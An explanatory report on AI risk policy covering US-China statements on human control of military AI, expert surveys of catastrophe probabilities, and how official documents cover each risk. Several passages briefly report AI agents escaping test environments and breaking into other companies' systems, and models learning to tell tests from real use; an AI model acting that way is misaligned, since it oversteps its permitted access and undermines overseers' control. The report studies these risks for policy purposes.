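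On 16 November 2024, at a summit of Pacific economies in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. It was the first such joint statement by the two governments, and each published it in its own account of the meeting.

The statement covers only the decision to use a weapon, not the software that tells a president whether an attack is under way. Under its terms, a leader with six minutes to respond to a mistaken AI warning would still be in control of the decision. The statement also has no legal force, so neither later leaders nor generals have to follow it.

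Trump and Xi took up AI more broadly at their Washington summit on 24 and 25 September 2026. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a follow-up exchange in November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that they also agreed to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, though officials still had to settle the details in mid-November. The channel could matter a great deal if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid, as agents had broken into other outside systems that summer, because officials in Beijing would want to know quickly that it was not an attack.

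Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they will find it very difficult to take aggressive action together because they believe AI is valuable for global competition.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three of his statements about it, which do not all describe the same promise. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would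 apply to every drone strike, while the last applies only to the start of a large operation, after which software could choose all the targets.

According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a more general remark by Xi in an account carried by Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence does not mention armed forces, and Xinhua presented it as Xi's proposal rather than a joint agreement. The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but no breakthrough.

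Bessent may have described a real exchange that Chinese officials preferred not to publish, or he may have turned a general remark by Xi into a military commitment. The 2024 statement makes the first explanation more believable, since China had already accepted a similar idea for nuclear weapons. But both governments published the same commitment in 2024, and this time they did not.

Neither government has defined "major". The word would cover an invasion of Taiwan but might not cover a robot boat firing on a coastguard vessel during a standoff. Such an incident could plausibly start a war, because the two sides' machines could exchange fire before either president knew about it. "Involved" is just as vague. It could mean an officer who studies each target, or a general who approves a campaign and leaves the rest to software. The strike at Minab would have satisfied the understanding, because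 people approved the target.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Liao also said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without those scenarios, officials would struggle to say which decisions to put on the list.

### How would anyone check?

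Cold War treaties limited things that inspectors could count. The later New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Limits on autonomous weapons could be harder to verify, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that does not. The difference may be a software setting that an army could change soon after the inspectors left.

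To verify a rule on human control, inspectors would need to see the software and confirm that weapons in the field run the same version. They would also need records of who approved each attack, what that person saw and how long they took. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep these records themselves and give a treaty body only a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. After a disputed strike, inspectors could ask for the original record and check it against the fingerprint. The army could keep its everyday operations secret, but it could not change the record of a strike without inspectors detecting it.

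This would prove that somebody pressed a button, but not that they exercised any judgement. A treaty could help a little by setting a minimum review time per target, and the records would show whether an army had kept to it. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran. If one officer had reviewed them all, each would have received less than a minute and a half, though in reality many people shared the work. Commanders would need an exception for defence against incoming missiles, where a minute is too long.

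States have several reasons to refuse. Software and strike records could show an enemy what a weapon's sensors miss. Records from nuclear command would be more damaging, because they could reveal which communication links to cut before a first strike. Armies also worry about cheating in wartime. When an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, the operator can no longer approve its actions. A side that lets its drones continue without approval then gains an immediate advantage over one that keeps its promise.

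States sometimes follow arms rules that have no verification. They have largely respected the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspections, but armies had little use for those weapons. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which also has no inspections, because its leaders thought germ weapons were worth the risk of getting caught. States would probably be tempted to break a ban on autonomous drones too, since speed and resistance to jamming are valuable in almost any battle.

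A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is easier to believe without inspections, because a leader usually gains nothing by handing that decision to software. The exception is a leader who expects to be killed in a first strike. Soviet engineers built the Perimeter system to allow retaliation after the leaders were dead, but even then they reportedly left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

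## How likely do experts think these outcomes are?

Expert estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from well under 1 percent to 70 percent, partly because the experts were judging different events, from a $100 billion loss by 2030 to the death of every human by 2100. In two large recent surveys, experts ranked deliberate misuse near the top of the list of AI risks. They agree much less on the chance that AI kills millions of people, and nobody has a track record of predicting that kind of event.

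### AI specialists on the years to 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 people from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

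The experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each one, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm according to how likely each level was by September 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm to society such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | 95% interval | With "pragmatic" safeguards |
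| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, whether by criminals or armies. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. A model that helps someone make a pathogen fits both categories, so the two figures overlap. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states release unsafe systems because they are racing each other. These experts therefore counted the race itself as a danger, while the White House has mostly worried that the US will lose it.

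Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards. Adding these probabilities would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that estimate, and they note that the disasters are probably correlated.

The threshold is also lower than the word "catastrophe" suggests. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an AI-enabled cyberattack that did as much damage would count. The chance of a million deaths could therefore be far lower than 21.5 percent, but the survey results can't be separated by type of harm because the experts did not say which kind they had in mind.

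With "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, the estimates fell for every risk, but none fell below 5 percent. Five stayed above 10 percent: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing law. The answers therefore suggest that governments and companies could nearly halve some of these risks, but they don't show how.

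Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 84 people rated weapons and cyberattacks, but only 34 rated environmental harm. All the experts could choose from the full list when naming their three biggest concerns, and they agreed little. Only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer.

### American security practitioners

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed people closer to military decisions. The researchers work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people based in the United States answered more than 70 questions, and 87 percent of them worked or had worked for the US government.

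The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the survey. It hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but a funder with a strong view is still a reason to look closely at how the questions were worded and who was invited.

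When asked to name the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72 percent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems tied with people gradually handing decisions over to AI, at 39 percent each.

The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but respondents disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Respondents were less worried about mass death. Only 26 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

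These answers are consistent if respondents expected most losses of control to be survivable, like the "deviation" or "bounded" cases that Stix and colleagues describe. But the phrase "outside human control" was vague. Read broadly, it covers the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, which OpenAI disclosed six days after the survey closed. On that reading, the event that respondents gave a one-in-three chance over ten years had already happened.

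Of the 56 survey respondents who gave definite answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level they would accept, 61 percent put the risk at or above that level. This includes 45 percent who put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16 percent who put it in the same range. Together they are about 34 of the 111 people surveyed, so the foreword overstates the result when it describes them as "a majority of respondents". Of the full sample, 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

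#### War, nuclear command and biological weapons

The respondents worried most that military AI would push decisions faster than human commanders can follow, and 62 percent put this among their top three concerns. Fifty-four percent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 percent thought it would reduce that risk.

Nearly all of them (96 percent) wanted people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sixty-one percent supported arms control for weapons that use AI, and 56 percent supported a ban on lethal weapons that act without human authorisation.

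Of the 42 respondents who answered the specialist questions on nuclear weapons, half thought the risks of putting AI into nuclear command outweighed the benefits, and 21 percent were positive about it. They worried more about accidents than sabotage. Their top risks were a faulty AI warning or recommendation, and officers trusting the AI too readily because they have little time. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi does not address either of these risks.

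The section on chemical and biological weapons had 25 respondents, so one person could move a result by about four percentage points. Fifty-two percent thought AI helped attackers more than defenders, and 12 percent thought the opposite. About two-thirds said AI already raised the risk of biological weapons or would do so within three years. Respondents disagreed about what limits an attacker. Some were alarmed that AI can design new pathogens, while others said that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen is the hard part.

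### Older surveys and newer forecasts

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the best-known survey of AI researchers, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one question, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median was 5 percent. The mean was much higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

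Other researchers in the same survey answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, higher than the median for the broader question. This is inconsistent, because an outcome with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to picture. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of a result as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

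In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting things like elections and economic events. The two groups debated for months, but their views hardly moved closer together. Superforecasters gave a 2.1 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance of extinction, figures that The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) repeats. The tournament's AI experts put the same risks at 12 and 3 percent.

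Researchers still disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10 percent. A quarter of them put it at 1 percent or less, and another quarter at 25 percent or more.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI systems as forecasters. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, is involved. In its forecasts, the chance that AI kills around a billion people is less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5 percent.

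The highest estimates come from individuals. Klainerman (2026) lists two in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not slow down together.

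### Why the figures differ so much

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% (extinction: 0.38%) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 2100 | 12% (extinction: 3%) |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
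| AI specialists, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or equivalent, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5%; 12% with safeguards |
| 111 US security practitioners, 2026 | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33% |
| The same practitioners | Over 10 million deaths | 2050 | 26% of them said at least 10% |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | AI kills around a billion people | 2030 and 2050 | Under 0.5% and under 5% |

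A few of these comparisons change only one thing at a time, which gives a rough idea of how much each factor matters.

Estimates depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. The superforecasters' estimate for the death of everyone was less than a fifth of their estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity. The thresholds in the tournament and the MIT survey are even further apart, because a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people and the MIT survey's threshold was a million. The MIT experts could also count purely financial disasters.

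The choice of respondents affects the estimates about as much. In the tournament, AI experts gave probabilities six to eight times higher than superforecasters did for the same events by the same date. Self-selected groups can differ even more. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who had been asked a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend. The audience's question, adapted from the researchers' one, was also worded slightly differently, and AI had advanced for two more years.

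Time spans can mislead in either direction. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over T years would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

where p is the chance in a single year. A 21.5 percent chance over five years works out at about 4.7 percent a year. If that continued until 2100, a catastrophe would be about 97 percent likely. Nobody has good reason to think the risk is constant, but the calculation shows why a five-year figure should not stand beside a figure for the whole century without a warning.

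The estimates still differ widely when they use the same end date. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave AI catastrophes by 2030 a probability of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The MIT figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times higher. The MIT question's lower threshold and the choice of respondents must explain most of that difference, but nobody has asked both groups the MIT question to find out how much each contributes.

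Finally, some estimates depend on a condition. Williams's 70 percent estimate assumes that nobody intervenes. In the 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes clear that this assumes AI comes to outperform people at every task. Other forecasters don't state their assumptions. A reader commenting on Hanania's article suggested that some optimists are counting on governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, a minister could not soundly cite their low estimates as a reason not to regulate, because those estimates already assume regulation.

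### The evidence for each risk

A probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. The most useful source for that is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, in which more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio review the research. The report assesses the evidence risk by risk and does not give a single probability of catastrophe.

Their evidence is strongest for hacking. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in their attacks, though it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end. For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence came mainly from tests. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It was still uncertain how much that help would matter in a real laboratory, and the security practitioners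 were divided on the same question.

Experiments showed that AI-written text could change people's beliefs about as well as text by human authors, but the reviewers found little sign that it was widely used for manipulation. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, though they saw models getting better at working on their own and at telling a test from real use. They also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely the worst outcomes are.

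That assessment came out before the escapes of summer 2026, which strengthened the evidence for milder losses of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which people have no clear way to regain control, and none of the disclosed cases met that definition.

The review discusses hackers who work for states, but none of its eight chapters on particular risks is about armed forces, targeting software, autonomous weapons or nuclear warning systems. No scientific review of comparable standing covers those subjects. The MIT survey puts autonomous weapons in the same category as criminals' malware, so its results don't isolate military risks. The best recent survey evidence on military risks is therefore the opinion of 111 Americans, 42 of whom answered the nuclear questions.

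### How good have the forecasters been?

Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad shortly before the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published the tournament's first accuracy scores. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching that standard by 2025, and experts had given it an 8.6 percent chance.

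This is a reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe, particularly those from 2022. Someone who expects powerful AI decades later than it arrives will also expect fewer disasters by any given date. But it does not show that the higher estimates are right, because predicting how fast a model improves at mathematics is a different skill from predicting whether a terrorist group will use it or whether defenders will patch their systems in time. The AI experts also underestimated the pace of progress, and their predictions of mass death are untested because no such event has happened.

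The way respondents were selected could bias the results in the other direction. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves and acknowledge that those who answer surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters did. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and say their sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue.

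A neutral panel may not exist. People who know enough to judge 24 technical risks have often chosen to work in the field because it worries them, while generalists with good forecasting records may not know what the latest models can do. The *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) partly addresses this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in November 2025 with 339 experts and surveys them about once a month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. All three groups answer the same questions, so differences between them cannot come from the wording. Repeated rounds also show whether people change their minds after an event such as the escapes.

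### Are single probabilities worth using?

"P(doom)", short for the probability of doom, became a common expression in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026; first published in 2024) argues that such a number makes a vague fear look like a measurement. Insurers can use past car crashes to estimate the risk of future ones, but there are no past AI extinctions to count and no tested model from which to calculate a probability.

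They accept forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but they are concerned about how governments use the numbers. A government that restricts people's freedom or imposes large costs owes the public an explanation, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent does not provide one.

*We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist who served on Nathan Sears's dissertation committee, makes a related distinction between risk and uncertainty. The odds of a lottery are known, but a percentage for extinction can only express how confident somebody feels. The essay accepts such numbers as long as everyone understands this. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, is more dismissive. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by our wishes, but she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

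These objections are convincing, but they apply to low numbers as well as high ones. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent rests on no better model than Hubinger's 10 percent, so a government that cited it as proof of safety would be making the same mistake. Governments also have to make some decisions before good numbers exist. Another reader of Hanania commented that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same response, since both are far too high. That seems right for cheap measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But a halt to AI development would also delay new medicines, so the decision to impose one could depend on whether the risk is 0.1 or 10 percent, and the estimates are least reliable in that range.

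Another criticism is that extinction is the wrong thing to ask about. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two writers who have spent much of their careers on environmental policy, recommends looking at specific routes to disaster instead. A 2025 study it discusses, by the American research organisation RAND, ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few working warheads, but hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, could still die. A government that planned only for extinction would have to treat such a war as a lesser problem.

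They also think too much of the debate is about models that act against their makers' wishes and too little is about people who misuse them. Both recent surveys partly support this, since misuse ranked at or near the top. But the writers also play down the escapes because they happened in tests that pushed the models to their limits, which they compare to test flights. This goes too far, because the models got into other companies' systems, and aviation regulators would worry about a test flight that crashed into somebody else's building.

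Asking about specific routes also makes forecasts easier to check. In 2028, for example, people will be able to look up whether a cyberattack using AI has caused $10 billion in damage. Harford sees this as an advantage of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which also covers losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public also considered smaller disasters and the cost of cybercrime, along with the death of a tenth of humanity. If forecasters get the smaller losses badly wrong, officials will have a reason to discount their figures for 2100. A good record would be weaker evidence that those figures are reliable, because the largest disasters may have causes that play no part in smaller ones.

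## Do official documents give most attention to the risks experts rate highest?

American federal documents give reasonable detail on weapons and cyberattacks, which experts rate among the gravest risks from AI. They contain almost nothing on the concentration of power, which experts rate nearly as highly. The risk they mention most often, weak security in AI systems themselves, is not in the experts' top five. Outside the United States, few governments have written rules on loss of control or CBRN weapons, though some of the others may have good reasons for not doing so.

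The American figures come from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which counted how often 684 federal documents refer to each of 24 kinds of risk. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about the same 24, so the two sets of results can be compared.

### How a language model read 684 documents

The documents come from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers that deal directly with AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University maintains the archive. Hung and colleagues used the federal documents whose last major step, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

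A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scored every document on every risk:

- 1 if the document does not mention the risk
- 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures
- 3 if it sets out explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more

A document counts as covering a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. For instance, a bill that creates an AI committee does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how oversight might break down.

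The researchers chose this model after a pilot in which five language models and six human reviewers classified the same six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. That is a small test, given that the model then made more than 16,000 classifications for risks alone (684 documents times 24 risks).

Hung and colleagues report two measures:

breadth = documents scoring 2 or 3 ÷ 684

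depth = documents scoring 3 ÷ documents scoring 2 or 3

For weapons and cyberattacks, 112 documents mention the risk (a breadth of 16 percent) and 48 of those discuss it in detail (a depth of 43 percent). Depth was below 50 percent for every risk, so most mentions are brief. Some drafters may have kept mentions brief to leave agencies room to adapt. Others may have wanted credit for naming a problem without having to deal with it. The scores do not distinguish between these motives.

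### The original comparison, by sector

Hung and colleagues used these counts to compare sectors of the economy. The experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 to 5. For each sector and risk, the researchers calculated

gap = (v − 1)/4 − s

where v is the vulnerability rating and s is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Suppose finance gets the top rating of 5 for fraud. Only 20 percent of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. To get one score per sector, the researchers squared its 24 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight.

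Finance had the widest gap on this measure. When the researchers also took depth into account, finance and healthcare had the two widest gaps. They caution that the scores are useful only for ranking sectors, because a rating out of five and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity. Banks and hospitals also follow detailed general rules that AGORA leaves out.

National security was the most frequently mentioned sector, appearing in 415 documents. Only 112 documents mention weapons or cyberattacks as a risk, so at least 303 of the 415 mention national security without mentioning that risk. Many of these are probably about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy or use AI.

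### Risk by risk

The table below compares Hung and colleagues' document counts for eight of the 24 risks with the chances of catastrophe from the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Those chances assume no new safeguards. The comparison is new, and Hung and colleagues did not compare individual risks with the experts' ratings.

| Risk | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
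| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 (18%) | 40 | 33% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 (16%) | 48 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 21 (3%) | 1 | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 38 (6%) | 10 | 26% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 251 (37%) | 41 | 16% |
| Governance failure | about 14% | 267 (39%) | 107 | 40% |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 (13%) | 25 | 27% |
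| System security | Not in the top five for severity | 332 (49%) | 73 | 22% |

The order of the rows matters less than it seems to, because the experts' average severity scores for their top five risks run only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, and the margins of error on the percentages overlap. The number of documents that mention each risk varies far more, with competitive dynamics appearing in twelve times as many as power centralisation.

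Officials and experts agree most about weapons and cyberattacks. This risk ranks tenth of the 24 by number of mentions, behind fraud and privacy, but third by depth of coverage, so legislators and officials who raise it are unusually likely to propose something specific. Dangerous capabilities rank ninth by mentions, and a third of the documents that mention them go into detail.

Official documents mention system security nearly three times as often as weapons and cyberattacks, but only one and a half times as many documents contain detailed measures on it. System security covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model's weights, while the weapons category covers attacks that people carry out with AI. A thief who steals a capable model can use it to attack others, so some of the attention to system security also helps with the risks that worry experts most.

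The clearest mismatch is over power centralisation, the risk that AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands. Only 21 documents mention it and one has detailed measures, compared with 48 for weapons and cyberattacks. Yet experts rated the two risks almost equally severe. When they named their three biggest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

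Hung and colleagues observe that harms tend to get little coverage when they are indirect or cumulative, or when nobody is clearly responsible for them. Power centralisation has all three features. Officials may also be reluctant to write a rule that could limit their own government. Existing competition and election law restrains concentrated power to some extent, but most of it is outside the archive because it rarely mentions AI.

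AI pursuing its own goals is the category closest to loss of control. Experts put the chance of a resulting catastrophe at about 17 percent, but only 38 documents mention it and ten cover it in detail. The gap has probably narrowed since the count ended in January 2026. Agents escaped from test environments that summer, and the White House accord has since included a request that companies monitor their models' alignment.

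Competitive dynamics is the fourth most mentioned risk, but this ranking may overstate how far official documents agree with experts. The count should include only documents that treat the race as a danger, so a document that merely urges America to beat China should score 1. A language model could easily confuse the two kinds of document, since both discuss competition heavily. The low depth of 16 percent is consistent with such errors but doesn't prove them.

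As with power centralisation, the attention federal documents give to environmental harm and inequality does not match experts' ratings of these risks. Even with pragmatic safeguards, experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12 percent for environmental harm and 11 percent for inequality. Environmental harm appears in 38 federal documents, two of which discuss it in detail. Inequality appears in 36, seven of which discuss it in detail.

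### How far to trust the counts

A count of documents is a poor guide to how much the government does. Hung and colleagues gave bills that never passed the same weight as laws. They also gave a major executive order the same weight as an enacted section of a flood-forecasting act that suggests AI as a possible research topic for National Weather Service fellows.

A single strong measure can also matter more than many mentions of a risk. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 led the company to switch off two models for everyone, but a study like this one would count it as one document, if the archive included it at all.

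The archive has two other gaps that particularly affect its coverage of weapons. It cannot include classified texts, such as the hacking benchmark that officials developed under the June 2026 order. It also leaves out most general laws, such as the federal laws against making a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's computers, which apply whether or not the culprit uses AI. The count of 48 detailed documents on weapons and cyberattacks is therefore a minimum.

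The language model also makes errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping project behind the study, warns that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the text only contains language about governance. The high counts may therefore be inflated, especially the 267 documents for governance failure. The same error would make power centralisation look more common than it is, so it cannot explain that risk's low count. Even if half of the 251 documents counted for competitive dynamics were errors, that risk would still come up about six times as often as power centralisation.

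The study's appendix also swaps the definitions of fraud and of weapons and cyberattacks, printing each beside the other's label. This is probably a layout mistake. But if the model used the swapped definitions, the real figures for weapons and cyberattacks would be 160 documents (23 percent), 62 of them detailed, and official attention would match expert concern somewhat better.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found much the same pattern across the whole archive of about 1,000 documents, with system security among the most covered risks and power centralisation among the least. This only weakly confirms the pattern, because most of those documents are from the US federal government and the scores come from the same method.

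Even a perfect count of how much attention official documents give each risk would not show how much each deserves. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how bad each risk is, but not which remedies work or what they cost. Officials could reasonably write little about a grave risk they cannot reduce. That excuse is not very convincing for power centralisation, since the experts thought pragmatic safeguards could cut the chance of catastrophe from 18 to 11 percent.

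### An earlier count by hand

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) took the opposite approach, using few documents and reading them closely. Its researchers went line by line through eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They avoided language models because these might invent or misread something. They identified 314 specific risks and sorted them into 45 groups.

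They too found a large difference between naming a risk and acting on it. The EU's AI Act and data protection law together mention risks from 23 of the 45 groups. Much of that coverage comes from recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims. They found that the AI Act imposes mandatory requirements for risks from only seven of those 23 groups.

All three governments' policies cover automated decisions, unsafe autonomous operation, privacy violations and discrimination, among other risks, but they do not all cover weapons. Of the three, only China's rules cover disruption of the social order, and only Biden's 2023 order covers the disempowerment of workers, which none of the company policies mention.

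AIR 2024 is less useful on catastrophic risks because it covers what companies forbid their users to do. It leaves out the separate policies in which developers explain how they test models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities before release. Governments have since replaced or changed several of the texts it covers, and Biden's order is no longer in force.

### Countries that build no frontier models

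Schwab and colleagues counted individual provisions instead of whole documents in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. In June and July 2026 they searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry guidance, and found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. They also recorded when a full search found nothing, which most trackers of AI policy do not do.

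The selection method was more likely to pick up rules on loss of control and CBRN weapons than rules on other risks. A document qualified if it either defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it) or responded to risks specific to such AI. Loss of control and CBRN weapons were the only risks for which any provision automatically met the second test.

Few provisions on assessing large-scale risks deal with the two catastrophic risks, loss of control and CBRN weapons. Each has 11, compared with 21 each for cyber risks and fundamental rights and five for concentration of power. Only five of the provisions on loss of control and six of those on CBRN weapons apply before a model's release. All of these come from the EU except one on CBRN weapons, which comes from a voluntary testing framework in Singapore.

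South Korea's AI law imposes binding duties on risk assessment but does not name any catastrophic risk. Britain names more risks than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but only in documents that make recommendations.

Bans that address these risks are even rarer. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, one concerns CBRN weapons and none concerns a model's ability to hack. Ninety forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid an ability and 13 forbid a result. Officials can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has misused a system. A ban on an ability could apply earlier, because testers can check for the ability before release, but none of the prohibitions sets a capability threshold.

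More of the prohibitions deal with loss of control, but they describe it in incompatible ways:

- Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that hurt or deceive people on their own.
- The Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a way to shut a system down immediately.
- India's guidelines ask for human approval of critical autonomous actions.
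- The EU's code of practice commits a company not to proceed in certain circumstances.

A developer could satisfy one of these and fail another. Provisions on testing whether a system can be stopped or overridden are also rare. Schwab and colleagues found four, three from New South Wales and one from India.

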